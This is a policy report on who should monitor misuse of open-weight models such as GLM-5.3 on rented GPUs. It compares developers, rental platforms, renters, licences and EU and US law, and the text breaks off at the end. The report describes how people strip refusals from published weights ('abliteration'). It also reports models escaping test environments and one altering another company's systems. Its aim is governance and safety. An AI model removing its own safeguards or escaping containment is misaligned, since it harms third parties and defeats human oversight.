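# Who Is Responsible for Monitoring Misuse When Open-Weight AI Models Run on Rented GPUs

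## How open-weight models run on rented GPUs and who can see what

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer (the organisation that trained it) has published its trained parameters, or weights. These are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and change it, and once other people have copies, the developer cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

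Running a large model takes more graphics processing units (GPUs) than most people own, but many companies lease these chips by the hour. They include large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), specialist GPU clouds ("neoclouds"), and marketplaces for other people's machines. In this report, all of them are called "GPU rental platforms" or "platforms", and the customer who leases the GPUs is the "renter".

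When a renter runs an open-weight model on a platform's GPUs, it is unclear who should monitor for misuse, which means looking for signs that someone is using the model to cause serious or unlawful harm and acting on them. The developer, the platform and the renter can each argue with some justification that the job belongs to someone else. The developer no longer has any contact with the model. The platform leases out hardware and mostly does not look at what runs on it. The renter can see everything but may be the person doing the harm.

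### One renter's path

GLM-5.3, a large language model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a convenient example. Its weights are on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a site where people download weights). Access is ungated, so people can download the weights without requesting permission or accepting terms. The model's record there, *GLM-5.3*, dates from 25 August 2026 and lists 141 weight files and about 442,000 downloads, though one person can account for many of those downloads.

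Next the renter needs a machine. Nebius, a GPU cloud, offers up to 32 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 data-centre GPUs "without approval or talking to sales", with machines that start in minutes, according to its sign-up page, *Self-service AI clusters*. Runpod, another GPU cloud, bills by the second and requires no commitment, according to its *GPU Cloud Pricing*.

On the machine, the renter starts an inference server, a program that loads the weights into GPU memory, takes in prompts and returns the model's replies. vLLM is a widely used free one. The setup in its guide, vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, takes a few lines of installation and one launch command, which names the model and fetches the weights from the hub. The guide's sample code sends prompts to "localhost", meaning the rented machine itself, and has "EMPTY" in the access key field because there is no company at the other end to issue a key.

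After that, neither Z.ai nor Hugging Face is involved. The renter may be the only person prompting the model, or may use it to build a service, such as a chatbot, for end users who don't know which model or platform it runs on.

The developer of a closed model, by contrast, keeps the weights, runs the model on servers it controls, and gives customers access through an API (a connection over which one program sends requests to another). Every prompt and reply passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can log them, run classifiers that flag suspicious text, and ban accounts. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a provider can monitor and rate-limit a remote API and block a user at any time, while a model on someone's own hardware is hard or impossible to monitor. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, from the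 non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that people misuse closed models too. But the provider of a closed model has direct means of noticing misuse and responding to it.

Use of an open-weight model can still be monitored, and who can do so depends on who operates the inference server. A company can offer a published model through its own API. The GPU cloud GMI Cloud counted ten third-party companies, including Nebius, doing this with GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the series. Such a host is in roughly the same position as a closed developer. Partnership on AI likewise observes that hosts that run inference for their users may be able to monitor usage much as application developers can.

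### The forms of rental

The most basic kind of rental is bare metal, where the renter gets a whole physical machine, normally with none of the platform's software running underneath. The platform controls the power, the network connection and the building, so it can cut the renter off, but it would have to tamper with the machine to read a prompt.

A virtual machine is one of several simulated computers that share a physical one. The platform owns the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware, and in a conventional set-up whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine running on it. AWS has designed its system to remove that ability. It states that no person or system has any mechanism for reading the memory of a rented instance, and AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company making the same promise about data that customers send to GPUs. If AWS's account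 of its own design is right, it could not read a renter's prompts even if a law required it to, unless it rebuilt the system. Confidential computing goes further by having the hardware encrypt the renter's data, so that the machine's owner sees only ciphertext, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*.

Runpod rents out containers, which are isolated groups of programs that share the host machine's operating system with other containers. Runpod's *Keeping Data Secure* explains that the container's GPUs are reserved for one customer while it runs, but the machine, typically with four to eight GPUs, can host other customers at the same time. The isolation keeps customers apart but does much less against an administrator of the host, who can generally look inside a container. The main barrier to Runpod doing so is policy, and the company says that it "does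 not actively monitor workloads" on Secure Cloud, its tier of vetted data centres. It does keep an audit log of account activity, which records who did what to which resource. The log can show when an account started a machine, but not what the model then wrote.

On a peer-to-peer marketplace such as Vast.ai, the machine belongs to a third party, which may be a data centre or a private individual, and the marketplace handles the matching and payment. Vast.ai's page *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* argues that hosts have "limited incentive" to look at client data, partly because it takes them time to earn trust and verified status. That may well be true, but a host could still look. The arrangement also divides information between the marketplace, which has the customer's account, and the host, which has the machine. The same split can occur on clouds that look ordinary. SemiAnalysis'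 *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, reported complaints from Runpod customers that the company does not tell them whose hardware they will use.

With a managed endpoint, the platform runs the model and the customer only sends prompts. AWS also sells this service, as Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may run automated checks for activity that breaks its own terms or those of the model's developer, and for certain models it may store or review inputs and outputs. AWS may therefore scan a prompt sent to Bedrock, but by its own account it cannot access the same prompt when a customer runs the same model on a GPU machine rented from AWS.

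A platform that can look at customers' data is not obliged to do so. Hugging Face also runs managed endpoints, and its *Security & Compliance* page says the company does not store the data that customers pass to them, though it keeps logs for 30 days. This is a business decision that the company could reverse.

### Who sees what, and who can stop what

The table shows each party's usual position. "Telemetry" means technical readings such as power draw, memory use and GPU load, which do not include the customer's data. "Machine rental" covers bare metal, virtual machines and containers.

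| | Developer | Model hub | Platform: machine rental | Platform: managed endpoint | Renter | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter's identity | No | Internet address, and account if there is one | Account details, verified or not | Account details, verified or not | Yes | Only what the renter discloses |
| Payment | No | None for a free download | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only their own |
| Network traffic | No | The download | Volumes and addresses, not encrypted contents | All requests to the endpoint | All traffic of the service | Only their own |
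| Telemetry | No | No | Some or all, depending on the form of rental | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights | The original, not private altered copies | Whatever people upload | Not in normal operation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts and outputs | No | No | Not in normal operation | Yes, if it chooses to look | Yes | Only their own |
| Can stop | Its own future releases | Further downloads from its site | The whole machine or account | A single prompt or an account | Any prompt or end user | Their own use |

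The two platform columns differ completely in the rows that matter most for monitoring. A managed endpoint lets the platform refuse one request and answer the next. A platform that rents out machines can only switch off the machine or close the account, and it would usually have to decide without having seen a single prompt. If the renter is a company with thousands of honest customers and one fraudster, switching off the machine cuts off all of them.

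That example also shows the difference between two situations that people often confuse. If an end user of an honest renter's service misuses the model, the renter has the prompts and every reason to act, and the platform hardly needs to know. If the renter is the one misusing the model, only the renter can see the prompts, and the renter wants to keep them hidden. Most of the disagreement about platforms concerns renters who misuse the model themselves.

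### What it takes to run GLM-5.3

The amount of memory a model fills determines whether a misuser needs a platform. The weights have to fit into GPU memory, with room for the text being processed. The hub record *GLM-5.3* lists 753.3 billion parameters for the model. About 751.2 billion take one byte each and 2.1 billion take two, for a total of 755.4 gigabytes (GB). The record gives total storage as 755.7 GB, which rounds to the reported figure of 756 GB.

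vLLM notes that only about 39 billion parameters are active at a time, because GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, one that uses a different small part of itself for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation but very little memory, since the next token may need a different part and the server has to keep all of them ready.

For the extra room, Solaiman and colleagues give a rule of thumb of about 20% on top of the weights:

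756 GB × 1.2 ≈ 907 GB

The number of GPUs needed is the memory the model requires divided by the memory of one GPU, rounded up. Data centres commonly install eight GPUs in each machine. The prices below are on-demand rates for all eight, from Runpod in early December 2026 and from Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* in late November.

| GPU | Memory each | GPUs needed for 907 GB | Memory of eight | Runpod, per hour | Nebius, per hour |
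|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 12 | 640 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| H200 | 141 GB | 7 | 1,128 GB | $42.32 | $43.20 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 6 | 1,440 GB | $71.92 | $68.00 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 4 | 2,304 GB | $83.92 | $76.00 |

So the cheapest whole machine in the table that can hold the model has eight H200s and rents for a little over $42 an hour. vLLM's guide recommends the same machine. The 20% is only a rough estimate, because longer conversations take up more memory. For GLM-5.3's full context of about a million tokens, the guide recommends eight B200s.

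These are list prices, and a patient renter can pay less. When capacity is slack, Nebius rents preemptible H200s, which it can take back, from $0.79 an hour each, or $6.32 for eight. GMI Cloud has advertised bare-metal H200s at $2.60 an hour, or $20.80 for eight. Compressing the model can also lower the cost. vLLM lists a version of GLM-5.3 compressed to about 465 GB, which would fit in the memory of four B200s with the same 20% allowance. Runpod rents four B200s for $35.96 an hour.

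Sarı found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median on-demand rate for the latest generation of GPUs more than doubled between October 2024 and November 2026, from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for each GPU. The rate for the group that includes the H200 rose far less, from $1.35 to $1.60, but that group also contains older and smaller cards.

Buying the GPUs costs far more than renting them briefly. Solaiman and colleagues put an H200 at roughly $32,000 in early 2025, so eight would have cost $256,000, not including the server. The same money would rent eight for about 6,000 hours at Runpod's rate, or more than eight months of continuous use. Renting them for five hours costs about $212. An individual can afford that, but would probably leave an account and a payment record with some platform.

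A small model can run on hardware its user owns. Eight billion parameters at two bytes each take 16 GB, or about 19 GB with the allowance, and an RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming, has 24 GB. Solaiman and colleagues mention a model of this size that runs on a personal computer and was distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained to imitate that larger model). The user could rent an RTX 4090 from Runpod for $0.89 an hour, but someone who already owns one has no reason to, and then no platform is involved that could check for misuse.

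### Removed refusals and the kinds of misuse

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. These refusals are stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can train them away or edit them out. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and they cite research showing that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose. A copy with its refusals removed is called an abliterated model. People upload these copies to hubs, where others can download them without knowing how to remove refusals themselves.

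Developers of closed models run classifiers outside the model as a second safeguard, and customers cannot change or disable them. Developers of open-weight models can publish similar filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone may add to a service. But on a rented machine, the renter decides whether to install one.

The kinds of misuse that come up most often in this debate are cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, sexual abuse images and fraud. Özcan and colleagues report a broad expert consensus that future models will probably give significant help to motivated people of average expertise, with tasks from creating new pathogens to carrying out automated cyberattacks. The heading of the vLLM guide for GLM-5.3 already advertises "Emergent Cyber Capabilities". Partnership on AI is more concerned with fraud, harassment, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

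These harms leave different traces. Fraud victims complain, and abusive images often surface on social media, where other companies can find them. A conversation about how to culture a pathogen may leave no trace except the prompts and replies, and on a rented machine only the renter has those. The harms probably also require different hardware. An image generator can run on a home graphics card, but running the strongest open-weight model for a long hacking campaign requires something like the eight-GPU machine above.

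### Four answers

People give four main answers to the question of who should monitor misuse. Some hold the developer responsible, because it chose to publish the weights and was the last party able to test and harden the model before others had copies. Others hold the renter responsible, because it runs the model, has access to the prompts and has signed a contract that forbids abuse. A third group wants platforms to verify their customers' identities (a know-your-customer, or KYC, check), because a platform that cannot read prompts can still know who is renting a machine and switch it off. Their opponents argue that platforms should not monitor at all, because this would mean surveillance of every renter to catch a few, who could move to their own hardware.

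## The case for holding the model developer responsible

People who want to hold developers responsible start from the fact that a developer chooses to publish its weights, and by doing so gives up the ability to see how people use the model. Z.ai could have offered GLM-5.3 only through its own API. It would then have received every prompt, and there would be no dispute over whether Runpod or Nebius should monitor for misuse.

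The developer also knows the model best. It chose the training data, ran the tests, and employs people who can work out what the model would do with its refusals removed. A GPU rental platform may not know which model a renter has loaded. Testing by the developer also costs less overall, because one thorough round before release covers every copy, whereas each platform would have to repeat its checks for each renter.

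If the developer of a closed model discovers after launch that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into networks, it can add a classifier or withdraw the model. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither for copies that people already have, so a developer that plans to publish the weights arguably has a duty to take more care before release than one that doesn't.

None of this lets the developer monitor misuse once others have the weights. Instead, people ask developers to do work before release that leaves less misuse to monitor, and to bear some liability if they skip it.

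### MacCarthy's argument for equal review

In August 2026 the US government was running a voluntary safety review of AI models that apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objected to the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy thinks banning open-weight models in general would be "a terrible idea", but argues that publishing the weights is a business decision that doesn't affect whether the model is dangerous in ordinary use.

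The main example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during cybersecurity testing through a testing contractor's misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from tests that version 1.1 should have to pass just because anyone will be able to download it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing developer Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site.

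These examples make a good case for testing against accidents. A model that leaves its test environment may do the same on an honest renter's machine, and a test of the released version can catch that. Deliberate misuse is harder to catch this way, because the person misusing the model may run a different version from the one that passed. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

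MacCarthy replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples) or by distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison with closed models is weaker than it sounds, though. Fine-tuning a closed model normally goes through the developer's own service, where the developer can screen the training examples and close the account. Distillation takes a great many queries, which the developer may notice. Someone who has downloaded the weights, or a ready-made abliterated copy, faces no such check.

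A review also needs a way to stop models that fail. The usual objection is that a ban would bind only law-abiding companies, because published weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that bad actors would still have to get the weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. Banned models would survive underground, as stolen credit cards do, but ordinary companies would avoid them.

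This is partly right. A hub can remove a model, which would put off casual users, but determined ones can get it elsewhere. In December 2023, the French developer Mistral released a model through a torrent link, which lets people copy files from one another without a central site. The claim about cloud companies fails for models that fit on a gaming card and holds best for the largest ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.3, and few people own a machine that could run it.

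The ban would also be hard for cloud companies to obey, because they would need to know which model a renter is running, and platforms that rent out machines normally don't. The plan relies on hubs and platforms to enforce the review, so anyone who accepts that duty also accepts that platforms must do some monitoring.

### What a developer can do before publishing

A developer that expects others to remove its model's refusals can remove them first and test the result. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss to perform as well as possible on biological tasks, with access to web browsing, and on hacking exercises. The altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High"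 risk level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

This largely answers the objection about altered copies, because it measures something close to what someone misusing the model would run. It has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on how hard the developer tries, and outsiders may find better methods after release. Second, if developers judge each new model against the open-weight models already available, every release makes the next one easier to justify.

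Filtering the training data is a more fundamental safeguard, since it aims to limit what the model knows and can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection against a person who already has the right papers.

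Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, which it calls its most capable open-weight model (Reuters, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training before it released the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

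The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it took back only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor. Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than its previous one, with a gain of 48 points instead of the 57.5 it would have had without the removal. Because the model succeeds about four times out of five, the failures will not much hinder an attacker who can try again.

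Filtering out attack material had a limited effect, probably because the new model got better at hacking largely by getting better at programming in general, which such filtering does not prevent. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a finished base model on tasks. Moonshot put much more computing power into that stage. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it. Knowledge of how to handle a particular pathogen is harder to pick up from other subjects, so I expect filtering to work better against biological misuse than against hacking.

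Maier also calls the announcement a launch post rather than a technical report, and notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until the weights came out. Still, the company measured how well its model could write working exploits, reduced that ability and published what it had done, which Maier considers unusual for a model launch.

The same launch is an example of staged access. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. Until it released them, it could watch for misuse as a closed developer can, but less than two weeks gave it little time to learn. By comparison, Meta disclosed the breach by Muse Spark 1.1 on 5 August, almost four weeks after that model went on public sale.

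Longer stages are possible. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration discussed a mandatory version in which access would widen as the developer evaluated the effects of each step. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) instead proposes giving leading US labs the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation.

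Finally, a developer can mark the weights so that it can recognise its model later. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained models to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. The developer can send that prompt to a suspicious chatbot to check whether it runs on the developer's model. The mark can survive further training.

A mark embedded in the model identifies the model but not the person running it, because a hub gives everyone the same file. To trace misuse to one downloader, the developer would have to hand out individually marked copies and check who received each one, which would end ungated downloads. Two downloaders could also compare their copies to find the marks. Marks could help against services that sell to the public, where the developer might otherwise never learn that its model was involved. They do very little about someone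 who misuses the model privately on a rented machine, because the developer has no chatbot to test.

### Licences as delegated monitoring

After publication, a developer's remaining tool is the licence, which can forbid certain uses or require someone else to do the checking. GLM-5.3's licence does the latter by requiring a security review of very large companies that host the model as a service.

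That group is a sensible choice because such hosts can look at prompts, but the requirement has large gaps. It leaves out smaller hosts and renters who run the model privately. On an ordinary reading, it also leaves out a platform that leases the machine and hosts no model. Even where the requirement applies, reviewing a company's security is different from watching what its customers do.

The legal force of such terms is doubtful, at least in the US. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reviews the possible grounds for enforcing them. A traditional open-source licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, so it depends on a copyright in the thing licensed. Model weights are numbers that a training algorithm produces, and courts could well treat them as purely functional, which would put them outside copyright. The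 developer might then argue that the licence is a contract, but some US courts refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Federal laws on computer intrusion and on getting around copy protection offer limited help.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Because downloads of GLM-5.3 are ungated, Z.ai might struggle to show that a particular downloader had agreed to anything. Someone who takes an abliterated copy from a stranger's page has had no dealings with Z.ai. A platform can more easily show that a renter agreed to its terms of service, because the renter opened an account under them.

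Developers do not behave as if their terms were enforceable. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that some had suspended accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image generators, has terms that would prohibit sexual images of people who did not consent. Many users made such images anyway, and no developer sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that misused open models. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the developers' inaction, since some developers are among the largest companies in the world.

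California nevertheless relies on licences in its AI Transparency Act of 2024, which requires certain developers to build hidden labels into AI-generated content and to make licensees keep the labelling working. A developer that knows a licensee has disabled the labelling must revoke the licence within 96 hours. But the developer of an open-weight model will usually find out only if someone reports it, and if Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, revoking the licence may not oblige the user to stop.

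They would rather have legislatures forbid harmful uses directly. They also think there are good reasons for many of these terms to be unenforceable, since the terms can discourage honest research and competition. The more basic problem for monitoring is that the companies that read and follow licences are mostly the ones that would have behaved well without them.

### What the law asks of developers

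The EU's AI Act already binds developers that provide general-purpose models in the EU. Article 53 excuses those that publish weights under a free and open-source licence from some of the documentation, unless the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is close to what MacCarthy wants, since developers that publish their weights still have the main duties. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may even cover models that a company never releases.

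The threshold may still miss strong open-weight models. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. With its 39 billion active parameters, GLM-5.3 reaches the threshold after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 39 × 10^9) ≈ 43 trillion tokens

Leading developers train on tens of trillions of tokens, so a model of this kind could be above or below the threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which adds to the total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

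GLM-5.3's licence could also affect whether its developer qualifies for the exemption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain scale. A developer may therefore lose the exemption by including a clause that singles out very large hosts, even though the clause is meant to improve security.

The duty to report serious incidents comes nearest to monitoring, but it depends on the developer hearing about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act also defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, so the definition fits the underlying models poorly. The Commission's guidelines extend it to serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its infrastructure, but the guidelines are not binding.

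Compensation for victims is less settled. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain from developer to user. A revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

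The United States has several proposals but no federal statute of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main bills in early December. The sponsors of one, the SAFE AI Act, had released its draft text that week, according to Targeted News Service. In the Senate, a separate group of negotiators is working on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its reported terms in mid-September, when the negotiators had published no text.

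| Proposal | What developers would face | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Government evaluators inside the company, who test models before internal or outside use, and federal safety standards | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act (Senate) | Testing by independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (House, revised) | Testing by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Federal government |
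| Senate duty-of-care draft | Duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks | Federal government, with appeal to a federal court |

For open-weight models, the last column matters most. A government can keep the weights out of circulation by stopping a release, but it can't bring them back with an emergency order after publication. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The emergency powers would come almost immediately.

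The liability provisions are less useful against misusers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The CLAIM Act, a House proposal from October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Both respond to the year's accidents. When Representative Sara Jacobs introduced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, she complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A renter who tells GLM-5.3 to break into a hospital's network intends the result, and it's not obvious that either proposal would make Z.ai liable.

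Some draft bills would also not cover many publishers of open weights. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* puts the bill's threshold at roughly 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. By the estimate above, a model with GLM-5.3's active parameters would need about 430 trillion training tokens to reach that number of operations. The Senate draft is aimed at the most capable models. In the US, according to Reuters, these come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three keep their strongest models closed.

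### The objections

Developers reply that they can't see what people do with published weights, so the law should not treat them as if they could. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, criticizes many AI proposals for assuming that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, which is often untrue of open development. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish.

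This rules out any duty to watch users, but not the duties before release. If anything, it strengthens those, because a developer that knows it will lose control of the model has a reason to test it more carefully first. Slater does not reject safety rules either. In recent California debates, open-source developers explained to lawmakers where draft laws did not fit and secured changes that kept the safety aims.

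The next objection, that a modified copy is someone else's work, excuses the developer more for some modifications than for others. A person who trains a model on a private collection of malware adds an ability that the developer may never have tested. But a person who makes an abliterated copy removes the model's refusals and adds little, so nearly everything harmful that the copy can do came from the original training. The developer could also have predicted this change, since people routinely abliterate popular models.

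EU rules leave a gap when someone removes a model's refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it escapes those duties, while the original developer can say that it tested a different version. Requiring developers to test an altered copy before release would close much of this gap. The draft Great American AI Act at least defines "material modification" and "substantial modification", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

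The hardest objection to holding developers responsible is that the law may not reach Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI, and says that programmers who want a model to download and modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. The EU's AI Act formally applies to a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe, and the Commission can order the developer to withdraw it. But a company with few assets in Europe might ignore the order, and even if it complied, copies already downloaded would remain. If US law bound only US developers, they might publish less, and people renting GPUs would use Chinese models instead.

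MacCarthy proposes requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to comply in order to have access to the US market, and using that requirement as leverage for an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. This could work on a developer that earns money from American customers, but one that only gives its weights away has less to lose. Moonshot's decision to cut its model's hacking ability shows that a Chinese developer may take precautions, but the company settled for 81% when it chose how much to cut.

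New duties would also come too late for models already in circulation. GLM-5.3 has been on Hugging Face since August, and nothing a legislature now requires of Z.ai will change what a renter can do with a copy.

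## The case for holding the renter responsible, and what rental contracts say

New duties on Z.ai cannot affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have, but the law can still regulate the people who run them. The renter chooses the model, decides whether to run the original or an abliterated copy, and either writes the prompts or decides who else may write them. On a rented machine, only the renter is in a position to log every prompt and reply.

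The renter also knows what the work is for, which often decides whether it is lawful. A security consultant hired to test a client's network may type almost the same prompts as a criminal trying to break into it. The consultant knows that the client gave permission, but a platform reading the prompts would have to guess whether anyone had.

Monitoring by the renter is also less intrusive. A company that runs a chatbot already receives its users' messages to answer them, so it can check them for misuse without any other company reading them. Holding the renter responsible fits ordinary ideas about hired equipment as well. If someone rents a van and uses it in a robbery, the police look for the driver, and the rental company is not normally held responsible.

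### Responsibility follows control

*Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) turns this intuition into a general rule for open-weight AI: responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices. With a closed model, one company makes most of those choices, but publishing the weights divides them among several parties. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website-building system Drupal, favours open weights.

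Buytaert's model for this is Drupal. Anyone can copy the code and use it to run a fraudulent website. The site's owner controls the content and is responsible for it, and the Drupal project does not become responsible just because someone used its code. The project controls how it handles security flaws, so it has duties there. It keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade.

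For AI, Buytaert would hold creators responsible for testing and the decision to release a model, and distributors such as Hugging Face responsible for the origin and integrity of the files. Product builders would be responsible for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. A renter can be a product builder, a user or both.

The rule is most persuasive for agents, systems that use a model to take actions with software tools. A model may write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the people who set up the agent allowed it. They can limit which systems the agent reaches, require human approval for its actions and keep a record of what it does. On a rented machine, the renter controls all of these settings.

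Buytaert's list does not include GPU rental platforms, which is a little odd. Buytaert looks at control because "it shows who could still have changed the outcome", and a platform that can switch off the machine could also have changed it.

### How Partnership on AI divides the work

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which the non-profit expanded in late 2024, is more specific about monitoring. Application developers (companies that build services on a model) should "closely monitor user interactions" and deal promptly with reports of misuse. Services that run the model for others should monitor usage directly and enforce their terms. A hub that only offers downloads can't monitor usage, so it should act on reports of abuse and make harmful models harder to find. The original developer should watch public forums and social media for signs of misuse.

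When application developers or hosting services find a violation, they should respond with anything from a warning to closing the account, and report severe cases to the authorities. These duties cover most of what a renter who runs a public chatbot should do about misuse.

The division comes from a workshop that Partnership on AI held with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024. The resulting chart assigns fifteen measures to four groups: developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. The accompanying map of the supply chain includes cloud companies, with AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the examples, but the chart assigns them no measures. None of the four groups fits someone who rents a machine to run an abliterated model alone well. At best, that person is an application developer with one user, and would have to monitor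 their own use.

Partnership on AI cites studies which suggest that a complex chain of companies can lead to responsibility "falling through the cracks". It also separates reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions, from intentional misuse. Product safety rules can reduce reckless use, but the organisation suggests that governments may also need protections outside the AI industry, such as security protocols at biological laboratories, to guard against intentional misuse.

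### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide duties with their clients under what they call the shared responsibility model. In *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?*, CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, says it manages the data centres, power, storage, computing hardware, network infrastructure and the software services it provides. Clients manage the operating systems on their virtual servers and their firewall settings. The software they choose to run and all of their data are their "sole responsibility".

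CoreWeave's reasoning resembles Buytaert's, since it makes clients responsible for whatever is within their "absolute control". Runpod's terms contain a similar clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Shared Security Responsibility Model*: "you are responsible for protecting all data".

Applied to misuse, this division of responsibility would put nearly everything on the renter, because an open-weight model is client software and the prompts are client data. But companies designed it for a different purpose, which CoreWeave describes as dividing "security and compliance" work. Clients use it to see which jobs they have to do themselves, such as configuring a firewall. A fraudster who keeps the software up to date and configures the firewall well has done the client's share of the security work. The client's "sole responsibility" for an application means that CoreWeave won't look after it, but that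 doesn't mean CoreWeave should keep it running after learning that it steals money.

### What renters sign

Renters accept the platform's terms when they open an account. These normally include an acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) and clauses about who pays if something goes wrong.

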